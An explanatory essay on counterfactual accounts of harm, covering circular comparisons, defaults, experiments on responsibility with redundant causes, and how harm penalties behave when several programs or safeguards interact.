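| 1/6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Two thirds of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and two thirds do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet two thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment. A doctor who switched from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones, would help more patients than she harmed with each switch, but would leave most of them worse off than if she had not treated them.

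Trials cannot measure how the same patient would have fared on each option, but the problem doesn't depend on these exact groups. Given the trial results in the example, weak antibiotics must leave at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment. Each of the two switches must help at least half of patients, and it can help exactly half only if the patients who do best on one option tend to do worst on the other.

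The circle arises because the method counts people and ignores how much each one gains or loses. If we use the outcome numbers as utilities, switching from nothing to strong antibiotics lowers utility by two points for a third of patients and raises it by one point for each of the others. Gains and losses also balance in the other two comparisons, and all three options have an average utility of 3.5.

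The formula of Richens and colleagues weighs each loss by its size, so it avoids the circle even if the default changes from one comparison to the next. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility, so a doctor who switches only when the benefit is greater than the harm raises expected utility every time and can never return to the option she started with. Beckers and colleagues also avoid the circle, by comparing all the options at once and giving each a single figure.

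The result does pose a problem for measures that report only the share of people harmed and use a different comparison for each pair of treatments. The measure Yan and colleagues use could have this problem if extended to three treatments. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* also calculates a harm rate by counting people, but only for an action that is better on average than the alternative, which prevents a circle. No circle can arise when there are only two outcomes, such as life and death, so the result does not affect the dispute about Treatments 1 and 2.

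Beckers and colleagues discuss a different kind of circle, from Norcross. He claims that most people think one early death is worse than five million headaches, that the headaches are worse than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, and that those risks are worse than the one death. Beckers and colleagues reply that people are imagining two different risks, ignoring the danger of driving to buy a painkiller but exaggerating that of a poisonous gas. That explanation doesn't apply to the tuberculosis case, where nobody has to judge a small risk.

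Sawant and Stensrud prefer ranking options by expected utility, which requires utilities but not defaults or paths. However, they show that suitable utilities can put the three tuberculosis options in any order. The ranking also fails to capture the distinction between Treatments 1 and 2 that started the debate, because both have the same expected utility.

### Fixing the default and the paths in advance

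Even without a general method for choosing a default, someone could at least choose it before anything goes wrong. A drug trial's protocol specifies the comparison treatment before treatment begins, and regulators could similarly publish a list of defaults for decisions by machines. The doctor's case would need two entries, one comparing the drug with no treatment and one comparing the doctor's conduct with the guidelines. No entry should depend on what the agent went on to do, which would exclude the $101 default in the repaid theft case.

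Evidence about customs and expectations could help to determine some defaults, such as a 20 percent tip. Beckers and colleagues cite experiments by Rigoli and colleagues in which people chose differently in high-value and low-value contexts, even though the probabilities and possible payoffs were the same. They suggest that the context changed people's default, but admit that it may have changed the utilities instead. But expectations are a poor guide where people are used to bad treatment, since a man who expects to be robbed every week is still harmed when it happens.

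Paths are harder to fix. The table tests three simple rules on four cases. In the last case, a gang boss orders a killing that would not otherwise have happened. The victim's loss counts as 1 in each case.

| Case | Expected verdict | Count every path | Block all paths through other people | Use the paths that give the most harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice steals the golf clubs before Eve can | Harm | 0 | 1 | 1 |
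| The officer stays on the bank | No harm | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The marksman's mercy shot | No harm | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The gang boss orders a killing | Harm | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No rule gives all four expected verdicts. The last rule gives the same verdicts in these cases as the definition of Beckers and colleagues. Their notion of strict harm does better, getting only the officer's case wrong, but it does not count Alice's theft of $1 as harm when the theft saves Bob from losing $2. Applying strict harm requires no choice of paths, though someone must still decide in advance which variables the model includes.

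Any such rule could be fairly tested by settling it on one set of cases and then applying it to new ones that neither group had devised. If it kept matching people's judgments, that would be a reason to write it into a standard. But if the modeler had to change the paths for each new case, she would only be using the definition to restate a verdict she had already reached.

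## What people judge when a backup cause was present

Most arguments about these cases appeal at some point to intuition. Carlson and colleagues find it more intuitive that each gunman in Two Shooters harms Z, and Beckers and colleagues defend their definition partly by what it implies about Batman's heart attack. Lewis thought that people had no clear judgments about simultaneous overdetermination. Psychologists can test claims like these, but they appear to have published no experiments on whether people judge that one of two sufficient causes, or a cause with a backup, *harmed* somebody. The existing experiments measure judgments about who was responsible for an outcome or what caused it.

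### Responsibility without making a difference

Police marksmen in London once shot dead a barrister who had aimed a gun at them. The post-mortem found wounds to his brain, heart and liver, each of which could have killed him by itself. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, use the case to introduce a measure of responsibility that Chockler and Halpern proposed in 2004:

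responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

N is the smallest number of other facts we would have to change to make the outcome depend on the person. The barrister's death would have depended on one marksman's shot if the other two had not fired, so N = 2 and each marksman gets 1/3. By the same formula, each gunman in Two Shooters gets 1/2. These numbers can add up to more than 1, since each gunman would get 1 if both bullets were needed to kill Z.

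To see whether people judge this way, Lagnado and colleagues asked 40 people to rate contestants in a team game. Each player had to click on a moving dot often enough before time ran out. Some teams won only if every player succeeded, some needed just one success, and others had mixed rules. Participants used a slider to rate how responsible player A was for the team's result. In one comparison, the rules of the game stayed the same but the number of changes needed to make A decisive varied:

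| Changes needed before the result depended on A | Mean rating out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 48 |
| 1 | 58 |
| 0 | 82 |
| 0 | 90 |

People held A much more responsible when he made a difference, which gives the CCA some support. However, the first two ratings were about halfway up the scale, while a strict but-for test would put them at zero. They also varied widely between people, with standard deviations above 30.

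*Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) used three experiments to test a simpler explanation, that people divide a fixed amount of blame among everyone who failed. In one of the games, C and D both had to succeed, along with at least one of A and B. If only B succeeded, the team didn't need A. People blamed A more when only C succeeded and the team did need A, although three players failed in both cases.

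One result of the 2013 experiment contradicts the formula. Suppose all four players on a team fail. If the team needed only one success, any of them could have prevented the loss, so each failure made a difference. If the team needed every player to succeed, each failure was enough for the loss, just as each bullet was enough to kill Z, so no single failure made a difference. People held A more responsible in the second case.

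Lagnado and colleagues attribute this to how critical a player seems before the game starts. A team that needs every player depends heavily on A, even if the others also fail. Across all the games, the formula alone correlated with people's ratings at 0.77, and adding criticality raised this to 0.90. A plain but-for test with criticality reached 0.89. The case for the formula therefore rests on particular comparisons like the one in the table, where the but-for test cannot explain why A gets any responsibility.

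X was critical in the same sense, because Z could survive only if X held his fire. Petersson could welcome this explanation. If people hold X responsible because Z's life depended on his restraint, they need not think that his shot made Z any worse off. Responsibility ratings also seem to be easily influenced by other things. In an earlier game that Lagnado and colleagues describe, people blamed a player more the further his answer was from the correct one, even when a smaller mistake would also have lost the game.

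### Causation when either act is enough

Standard jury instructions in California long included the but-for test in their definition of a cause. In *The Relation between Counterfactual ("But for") and Causal Reasoning*, Spellman and Kincannon (2001) argue from research on multiple sufficient causes that people cannot be using this test for all their causal judgments.

In *Normality and actual causal strength*, Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) asked about causation directly and varied whether the person had broken a rule. In one of their stories, Suzy and Billy enter a room at the same time and a motion detector goes off. In some versions the detector needs two people, and in others one is enough. Suzy is always allowed to be there, but in some versions Billy isn't. Participants rated their agreement with "Billy caused the motion detector to go off" from 1 to 7. A second experiment replaced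 broken rules with unlikely events. After excluding people who had misunderstood the stories, they analyzed answers from 426 participants in the first experiment and 370 in the second.

| Experiment | What the outcome required | Cause was normal | Cause broke a rule or was unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Both causes | 3.37 | 5.61 |
| Rules | Either cause | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| Likelihood | Both causes | 4.58 | 5.58 |
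| Likelihood | Either cause | 4.67 | 3.89 |

When either cause was enough, the average ratings were all within a point of 4, the middle of the scale. The standard deviations were about 2, so people seem to have disagreed with one another. Lewis's remark fits these results fairly well. But when Billy had broken no rule, people agreed more that he caused the outcome if his presence was unnecessary (4.18) than if it was necessary (3.37), so they weren't simply applying the but-for test.

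The fall from 4.18 to 3.25 is more surprising, because it means that breaking a rule made Billy *less* of a cause. Icard and colleagues had predicted this from a theory about which alternatives people imagine. On their theory, people sometimes imagine that the cause was absent and check whether the outcome disappears, and sometimes imagine that it was present and check whether it would be enough. The strength of a cause is then:

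P(absent) × necessity + P(present) × sufficiency

When either cause is enough and both are present, necessity is 0 and sufficiency is 1, so a cause's strength equals P(present). People are less inclined to imagine Billy in the room if he isn't supposed to be there, so P(present) and his causal strength both fall. The effect was real but small, accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in the first experiment and 4 percent in the second, after setting aside differences between the stories.

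This result bears on the suspicion that people call each gunman's shot harmful only because they blame the man who fired it. If blame distorted causal judgments, people should have judged Billy to be more of a cause when he broke the rule. Icard and colleagues don't rule out that blame plays some part, and it may influence judgments of "harm" more than judgments of "cause", because "harm" is the more accusing word. They also didn't test two wrongdoers at once. Their theory seems to predict low ratings for both gunmen, because people are not supposed to shoot each other.

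### Whether it happened and how it happened

The causal accounts of harm depend on people seeing the heart attack as the cause of Batman's death whatever the cannonball would have done. But an experiment with colliding balls suggests that people consider what would have happened otherwise. In *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021) compared pairs of situations in which the same things actually happened but different things would have happened without the cause. People's causal judgments differed greatly between the situations in each pair. This counts against the view that ordinary causal judgment depends only on the process that ran from cause to effect, a view that Schaffer's argument about the vandals might suggest.

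The model they used doesn't reduce to a but-for test, however. MIT CSAIL's *A Counterfactual Simulation Model of Causal Judgment* explains that it separates a cause's effect on *whether* the outcome occurred from its effect on *how* it occurred. X's shot made no difference to whether Z died, but without it Z would have had one bullet wound instead of two. Batman's heart attack likewise changed how he died.

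If people who are asked what caused a death answer by saying how it happened, that would explain why the heart attack seems to have killed Batman even though he was doomed. It would give less support to the claim that the heart attack harmed him, since only differences in well-being matter under the CCA. A critic of the CCA therefore still needs to show that people use the same broad notion of making a difference when they talk about harm.

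### Replaceable people and intentional hindrance

In the golf club case, Eve was ready to take Alice's place as the thief. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) study responsibility in roughly this kind of situation in *If not me, then who?*. Their model estimates how likely the outcome would have been to differ if someone else had taken the person's place. It predicts that we hold people more responsible the harder they are to replace, so Eve's presence should reduce the responsibility people assign to Alice, though not necessarily to zero. In each of three experiments, they asked 50 people about agents and another 50 about objects. They acknowledge in *Corrigendum to 'If not me, then who?'* that they did not assign participants to these groups at random, which makes differences between the groups harder to interpret.

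In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg report the experiments closest to the debate about harm. They cite the CCA as a definition of harm, and say that nobody had tested counterfactual accounts of help and harm as theories of how people understand these ideas. Their experiments are about hindering, meaning getting in someone's way, and they asked participants how responsible the hinderer was.

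Participants watched a red figure try to reach a star before time ran out, while a blue figure moved boxes to help or obstruct it. In two of the scenes, Blue deliberately blocked Red and Red failed. Without Blue, Red would have reached the star in one scene but still failed in the other. Participants held Blue more responsible in the scene where Red would have succeeded.

The first experiment had 200 participants, with separate groups of 50 judging Blue's intentions, its effort, what would have happened without it, and its responsibility. Wu and colleagues then used the other groups' answers to predict the responsibility ratings. In their best model, moving from the bottom to the top of the 100-point scale for intention raised predicted responsibility by 69 points, and the same move on the scale for whether Blue made a difference raised it by 25. In a second experiment with 150 participants,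 where Blue could also mislead Red about its plans, intention added 38 points and making a difference added 55.

Intention and difference-making therefore both matter, and how much each matters depends on the situation. That fits the view that X can be highly responsible for shooting Z without making him worse off. But we can't infer from it whether people would say that Blue *hindered* Red in the scene where Red was going to fail anyway, which would have been the more useful question for a theory of harm. That scene also lacks a second figure waiting to block Red, the kind of backup agent that makes preemption difficult.

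### Two causes judged together

Feit's theory requires people to make sense of several events together doing something that none of them does alone. Two experiments in *Plural causes*, by Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas, suggest that people can do this, at least for causation. In the paper's opening example, someone eats cheese, chocolate cake and blueberry pie, any two of which are enough to cause a stomachache. This has the same structure as Three Shooters. "Because I ate the entire dessert plate" may seem a better explanation than the cake or the pie alone. In the experiments, people's ratings of a pair of causes were not just a combination of their ratings of its members, and the ratings depended on how likely the events had been.

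This makes plural harm less of a philosopher's invention than it might seem, but it does not show that people would use it for the gunmen. One of the models Konuk and colleagues discuss rates a cause by how closely it correlates with the outcome across the alternatives people imagine. Suppose we imagine each gunman firing half the time, independently of the other. Applying the model to Two Shooters, and to the variant where Z dies only if both bullets hit him, gives these correlations with his death:

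| Candidate cause | Either bullet is enough | Both bullets are needed |
|---|---|---|
| X fired | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Both fired | 0.33 | 1 |
| At least one fired | 1 | 0.33 |

When either bullet is enough to kill Z, the two shots together score lower than X's shot alone, because the calculation compares both men firing with all three other possibilities, and Z still dies in two of them. Petersson insisted on much the same comparison, whereas Feit compares both shots with no shots. In Two Shooters, "at least one fired" scores highest, which fits the suggestion that being shot by at least one gunman is what harmed Z.

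The table shows a model's calculated predictions, not observed judgments. Konuk and colleagues found that models like this one predict most of people's judgments about plural causes but fail to explain some, especially when the outcome is bad.

### Asking about harm directly

Psychologists could ask people directly about harm. *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, by Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, already reports experiments on harm, though on a different distinction. A study of preemption could ask separate groups whether X harmed Z, whether he caused Z's death, whether he was to blame, and whether Z would have been better off without him. Batman's heart attack would be a useful comparison because nobody is to blame for it, and the shot fired into a corpse would test whether people accept the harmful pairs that plural harm implies. The same study could test Northcott's claim that framing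 explains what people say about the loan shark and the drink coupon.

If most people said that the heart attack harmed Batman, that would be good evidence against the CCA as an account of what "harm" ordinarily means. It would also challenge any definition defended by appeal to common sense. Formal theories of causation have already faced this problem. *Following the FAD* presents evidence that three of them, including the 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition and Halpern and Hitchcock's version with normality, fail to match ordinary judgments about several variations on one simple scenario.

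Someone who proposes the CCA as a guide to compensation or public policy could accept the result and keep her definition, because she is recommending a way to use the word "harm". The same goes for an engineer deciding whether a machine should lose points for taking what a thief would have taken anyway. He can use a survey to learn how customers will understand a promise that the machine does no harm. But most people's use of "harm" could be a poor guide to how the machine should treat Bob, including whether it should leave his golf clubs alone.

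## Several agents and redundant safeguards

A program that weighs harm when choosing an action must estimate how much harm the action would do. When several such programs act at once, each estimate depends on what the other programs do. If each action alone would be enough to cause the damage, a counterfactual account implies that no single action does harm, because the damage would happen without it. Programs that rely on this result can then cause the damage together.

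### Two pumps and one well

Suppose two farms and their neighbor Nora draw water from the same underground source. Each farm has its own program, which decides every evening whether to run the farm's pump overnight. If either pump runs, Nora's well is dry by morning. Let A = 1 if the first farm's program pumps, B = 1 if the second farm's does, and D = 1 if the well runs dry:

D = A or B

Pumping earns a farm 0.01, and losing her water costs Nora 1. Each program scores pumping as the farm's gain minus λ times the harm to Nora, with λ = 10 and leaving the pump off as the default. This adapts the harm penalty of Richens and colleagues to two agents, each of which treats the other's choice as a fixed circumstance. The first program's figures are:

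| What the second program does | Harm done by pumping | Score for pumping | Score for not pumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves its pump off | 1 | −9.99 | 0 |
| Pumps | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

If each program predicts that the other will pump, both pump, and both predictions are correct. Nora loses her water so that the farms can gain a total of 0.02. Raising λ makes no difference because it multiplies a harm of 0, so any gain above 0 still makes both programs pump.

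The programs could just as easily settle on leaving both pumps off. Suppose the first program assigns probability p to the second one pumping. The expected harm of its own pumping is then 1 − p, and it pumps only if p is greater than 1 − 0.01/λ. This means p must exceed 99.9 percent when λ = 10 and 99.99 percent when λ = 100. Even slight uncertainty about the other program therefore protects Nora, but programs that can read each other's plans may have no such uncertainty. They also won't learn to stop from their own records, because each program records a harm of 0 on nights when both pump.

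The result changes if the first program decides early and the second sees what it did. The second will pump only if the first has, so B = A. If the first had left its pump off, the second would have done the same and Nora would have kept her water. The total harm of the first program's pumping is now 1, so it leaves its pump off, and so does the second.

This works only if the first program counts total harm. Its direct harm is 0, because if we hold the second pump at its actual value, that pump still empties the well. Its indirect harm is also 0, because if we change only the second pump, the first still empties the well. A system that penalized only direct and indirect harm would therefore pump, however heavily it penalized each. By contrast, when Alice stole Bob's golf clubs before Eve could, the total harm was 0 and the direct harm was 1.

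Petersson could defend the two programs. When the second pump is running, switching off the first doesn't help Nora, and a program that maximized everybody's combined well-being would pump too. The fault lies in choosing one act at a time, whether or not the program uses a concept of harm. Somebody who chooses the rule for both programs can change what both pumps do. If one company supplied both programs, Nora would have kept her water had it supplied better ones, so even the CCA implies that the company harmed her. If two companies supplied them independently, the CCA implies that neither harmed her.

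### What other measures would charge each program

The next table shows what the first program would do under other rules, given that the second one pumps.

| What the penalty counts | Harm charged | Score for pumping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total or direct harm, when both decide at once | 0 | 0.01 | Pump |
| Harm of a single act under the modified Halpern–Pearl test | 0 | 0.01 | Pump |
| Harm of a single act under the 2005 Halpern–Pearl test | 1 | −9.99 | Don't pump |
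| The whole harm of any group the act belongs to | 1 | −9.99 | Don't pump |
| An equal share of the group's harm | 0.5 | −4.99 | Don't pump |

The principles of plural harm imply that the two acts of pumping together harm Nora, but they do not specify how much a designer should penalize each program. Each of the last two rows adds a rule that sets the penalty. Either rule protects Nora, because a program now scores higher by leaving the pump off, whatever the other program does.

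The quantitative definition of Beckers and colleagues leaves the same gap. It assigns a harm of 0 to any act that is not itself a cause, and 1 to the two acts together. A designer could close the gap by penalizing each program for being *part* of a cause. Unlike a penalty for membership in a plural harm, this one would not apply to a pump that came on after the other had emptied the well, provided the model recorded which pump emptied it.

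Penalizing a program for group harm has a drawback when the penalty cannot influence the other cause. Suppose a drought is about to dry up Nora's well anyway. The drought and the pump are each sufficient to dry it up, so a program penalized for their joint harm would leave water in the ground that Nora could never have used. A designer could reasonably limit the groups to acts by agents that the penalty can influence. But the reason for that limit is to get good behavior from programs. Someone who thinks the pump harms Nora when the other cause is such an agent, but not when it is a drought, would need a different argument.

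### When safeguards fail

Engineers often install two safeguards so that one can fail safely. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, describe a car that a human driver and a driving assistant control together. If there is an obstacle ahead, the car hits it only if neither of them brakes:

collision = obstacle and driver keeps going and assistant keeps going

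In their example, the driver is distracted, but a detector signals the obstacle and the assistant brakes. If the detector fails as well, the assistant keeps going and the car crashes. The crash would not have happened if the driver had braked or if the detector had worked, so each failure passes the but-for test and, on the CCA, harmed whoever was hurt. Kerkhove and colleagues connect causes of this kind to what agents could have done. On their view, the driver's choice caused the crash because the driver could have prevented it while everything else followed the equations.

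Other safeguards protect people only if all of them work. Suppose acid could enter a water tank through two pipes, each with its own valve, and a leak through either pipe would poison the water. If both valves fail, the water would still have been poisoned had only one of them failed. This is simultaneous overdetermination. Each valve's manufacturer can truthfully say that its product's failure made no difference, and on the CCA neither failure harmed the people who drank the water.

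Because either of the car's redundant safeguards could prevent a crash alone, a crash happens only if both fail. The two valves are not redundant, so one failure is enough and a second adds nothing. The "no harm" verdict therefore arises when two things go wrong in a system with no backup, not when true backups fail.

If a single power cut disables both valves, the power cut passes the but-for test, because the tank would have been safe without it. The verdict that neither valve's failure made a difference is hardest to accept when the valves fail independently.

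### Risk without an accident

In a third kind of case, somebody switches off one of two redundant safeguards and the other one holds. Nobody is hurt, so there is no harm under any of the definitions, although the risk has gone up. Suppose each safeguard fails 1 percent of the time, independently of the other. Over 10,000 occasions on which a hazard arises, we would expect both safeguards to fail together once, but a single safeguard to fail 100 times.

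| Arrangement | Accidents with both switched on | Accidents with one switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Either safeguard is enough | 1 | 100 |
| Both have to work | 199 | 10,000 |

In the first row, switching off a safeguard makes accidents a hundred times more common, yet it does no harm on 9,900 of the 10,000 occasions. An inspector who looked at 50 such hazards would have about a 60 percent chance of seeing no accident. If an accident counts as a loss of 1, the expected harm of switching off the safeguard is 0.0099 per hazard. Anyone who wants to discourage this has to use expected harm, because switching off a safeguard usually causes no actual harm.

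The expected figure is 0.0099, not 0.01, because one of the 100 accidents would have happened even if the missing safeguard had been on, since it would have failed. The CCA therefore attributes 99 accidents to the person who switched it off. The definition that Beckers and colleagues base on actual causation can attribute all 100, since it lets us hold fixed the fact that the safeguard did not break down. This disagreement has the same source as their dispute with Richens and colleagues about patients whom a drug kills before the disease can.

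In the second row, 198 of the 199 accidents with both safeguards on involve a single failure, which is a but-for cause, and the other involves two failures. At these rates, overdetermination is rarely a problem when tallying harm, but it is a serious problem for the people suing over that accident.

Small probabilities cause a further difficulty if a system copies the way people treat them. Beckers and colleagues discuss a driverless car that has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash per trip at the speed limit, and half that chance at 80 percent of the limit. Given the very large loss they assign to death, the slower speed has the lower expected harm, but most people prefer the faster one. Beckers and colleagues explain this preference by a weighting function that treats the tiny probabilities as 0. That may describe drivers well, but a controller that used the same weighting might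 treat a 1-in-10,000 accident rate as no risk, and it would then assign no value to a backup that kept the rate that low.

### Two agents and two safeguards

Agents can also go wrong by each relying on the other's safeguard. Suppose two programs each control one of two redundant safeguards, and a hazard is certain to arise. Each program can save 0.1 by switching its safeguard off. If it assumes the other safeguard is on, it calculates an expected harm of 0.0099. With λ = 10 the penalty is 0.099, which leaves a score of 0.001, so it switches its safeguard off. The other program makes the same calculation, so both safeguards are off and the accident is certain.

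The two estimates add up to 0.0198, but together the programs raised the probability of an accident from 0.0001 to 1. With the other safeguard off, each program did 0.99 units of expected harm, a hundred times its estimate.

Better information would prevent this accident. A program told that the other safeguard was off would calculate a penalty of 9.9 and leave its own on. With the two pumps, information has the opposite effect, because a program told that the other one is pumping calculates that its own pumping is harmless. Requiring programs to share their plans therefore makes redundant safeguards safer, but it may remove the uncertainty that was protecting Nora.

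### Agents that get in each other's way

Researchers who study robots and self-driving cars have run into overdetermination while trying to measure responsibility in traffic. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, start from the idea that an agent is causally responsible for another's path to the extent that it leaves the other fewer moves. A move is feasible if it does not lead to a collision. The score of agent i on agent j is:

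score = (V_expected − V_actual) / (V_expected + ε)

- V_actual is the amount of feasible action open to j, given what everyone else actually does.
- V_expected is the amount that would be open to j if i alone made its expected move instead.
- ε is a tiny positive number that prevents division by zero.

They limit the result to the range from −1 to 1. To calculate V, they divide j's possible accelerations into small patches, simulate each one, and add up the patches that avoid a collision. In one example, a robot cuts in front of a pedestrian and leaves her with 30 percent fewer feasible actions than if it had kept its speed and direction, so it scores 0.3. She slows down, which gives the robot 10 percent more feasible actions, so she scores −0.1.

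The expected move serves the same purpose as the default action of Richens and colleagues, and is just as disputable. When two groups meet head-on, giving way counts as a courtesy if everyone expects both groups to hold their course, but swerving right can count against an agent if everyone expects people to pass on the left.

In one test case, two agents accelerate from rest toward a third that stands between them, leaving it no feasible action. Yet each attacker scores 0, because if either had made its expected move, the other would still have hit the agent in the middle. The case has the structure of Two Shooters, and the paper lists it as a failure of the measure.

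This failure is awkward to repair because a similar score of 0 is an advantage of the measure in other cases. George and colleagues do not want to hold an agent responsible for a collision it could not have prevented, and they point out that such an agent scores 0. But each attacker is also unable to prevent the collision as long as the other keeps coming.

The zero also affects decisions. The paper shows how one of eight agents could use its scores to choose an acceleration, for example by minimizing its average score on the others or its worst score on any of them. These rules can pick different actions, but none would give an attacker a reason to stop if it predicted that the other attacker would keep closing in, because its own approach would add nothing to its score on the agent in the middle.

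### A score for groups

The following year, George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, extended the score to groups. They use a grid on which each agent has 17 possible moves: it can stay where it is or go one to four steps in any of four directions. The expected move is always to stay. The score of a group G on agent j is:

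group score = (n_expected − n_actual) / (n_expected + ε)

Here n_actual is the number of feasible moves j actually has, and n_expected is the number it would have if *every* member of G stayed where it was. This is Feit's comparison, not Petersson's, because it removes all the acts at once. It gives the two attackers as a pair a score of almost 1.

In the main scenario, a robot crosses the path of seven pedestrians. The robot and pedestrian 7 each score 0 on pedestrian 2 because they block the same two moves, but together they have a positive score. The robot restricts three of the pedestrians according to the individual scores and all seven according to the group scores. For seven of the eight agents, the group score identified at least one responsible agent that the individual scores had missed.

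A group score alone would not exclude bystanders, because adding an agent that blocks nothing leaves the score unchanged. To exclude them, George and colleagues sort the agents affecting each person into tiers. They first set aside any agent that gives the person more room to act, then look for single agents with a positive score, then pairs, then larger groups. The agents found this way form the top tier. They then look for agents that make a difference only when added to those already found, and put them in lower tiers.

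They also simulated eight agents under three patterns of movement, with 250 cases of each. Group effects were strongest when the agents crossed an intersection aggressively and weakest when they moved at random. These effects became less common as the other agents got farther from the person affected. So the individual score is most likely to miss someone in crowded, aggressive traffic, where people would also most want to know who was responsible.

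### Dividing a group's score

The group score does not measure each member's share of the responsibility. The tiers rank agents but assign no amounts, and they rank an agent that blocks a move by itself equally with two agents that block one only together. For penalties, George and colleagues suggest Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what a member adds over every order in which the members could join the group. Each of the two attackers adds nothing when it joins first and the whole amount when it joins second, so each gets half.

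The method also handles unequal contributions. Suppose one agent blocks two of a pedestrian's moves and another agent blocks one of those two. If we count lost moves, the first agent's share is 1.5 and the second's is 0.5, because the first is assigned all of the move it blocks alone and they split the other equally.

In the robot scenario, the tiers and the Shapley values produced similar but not always identical rankings, with correlations between 0.93 and 1. Pedestrian 4 restricts the robot individually, while pedestrians 2 and 7 restrict it only as a pair. All three are in the same tier, but pedestrians 2 and 7 rank higher by Shapley value. Shapley values also take a lot of computation, since the number of combinations doubles with each added agent.

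Neither method determines who owes what. George and colleagues measure only causal responsibility, leaving out what the agents knew or intended. They also measure lost moves, not lost well-being. Two friends walking on either side of a pedestrian take away many of her moves without harming her, so a group score would need a utility function to distinguish them from the two attackers.
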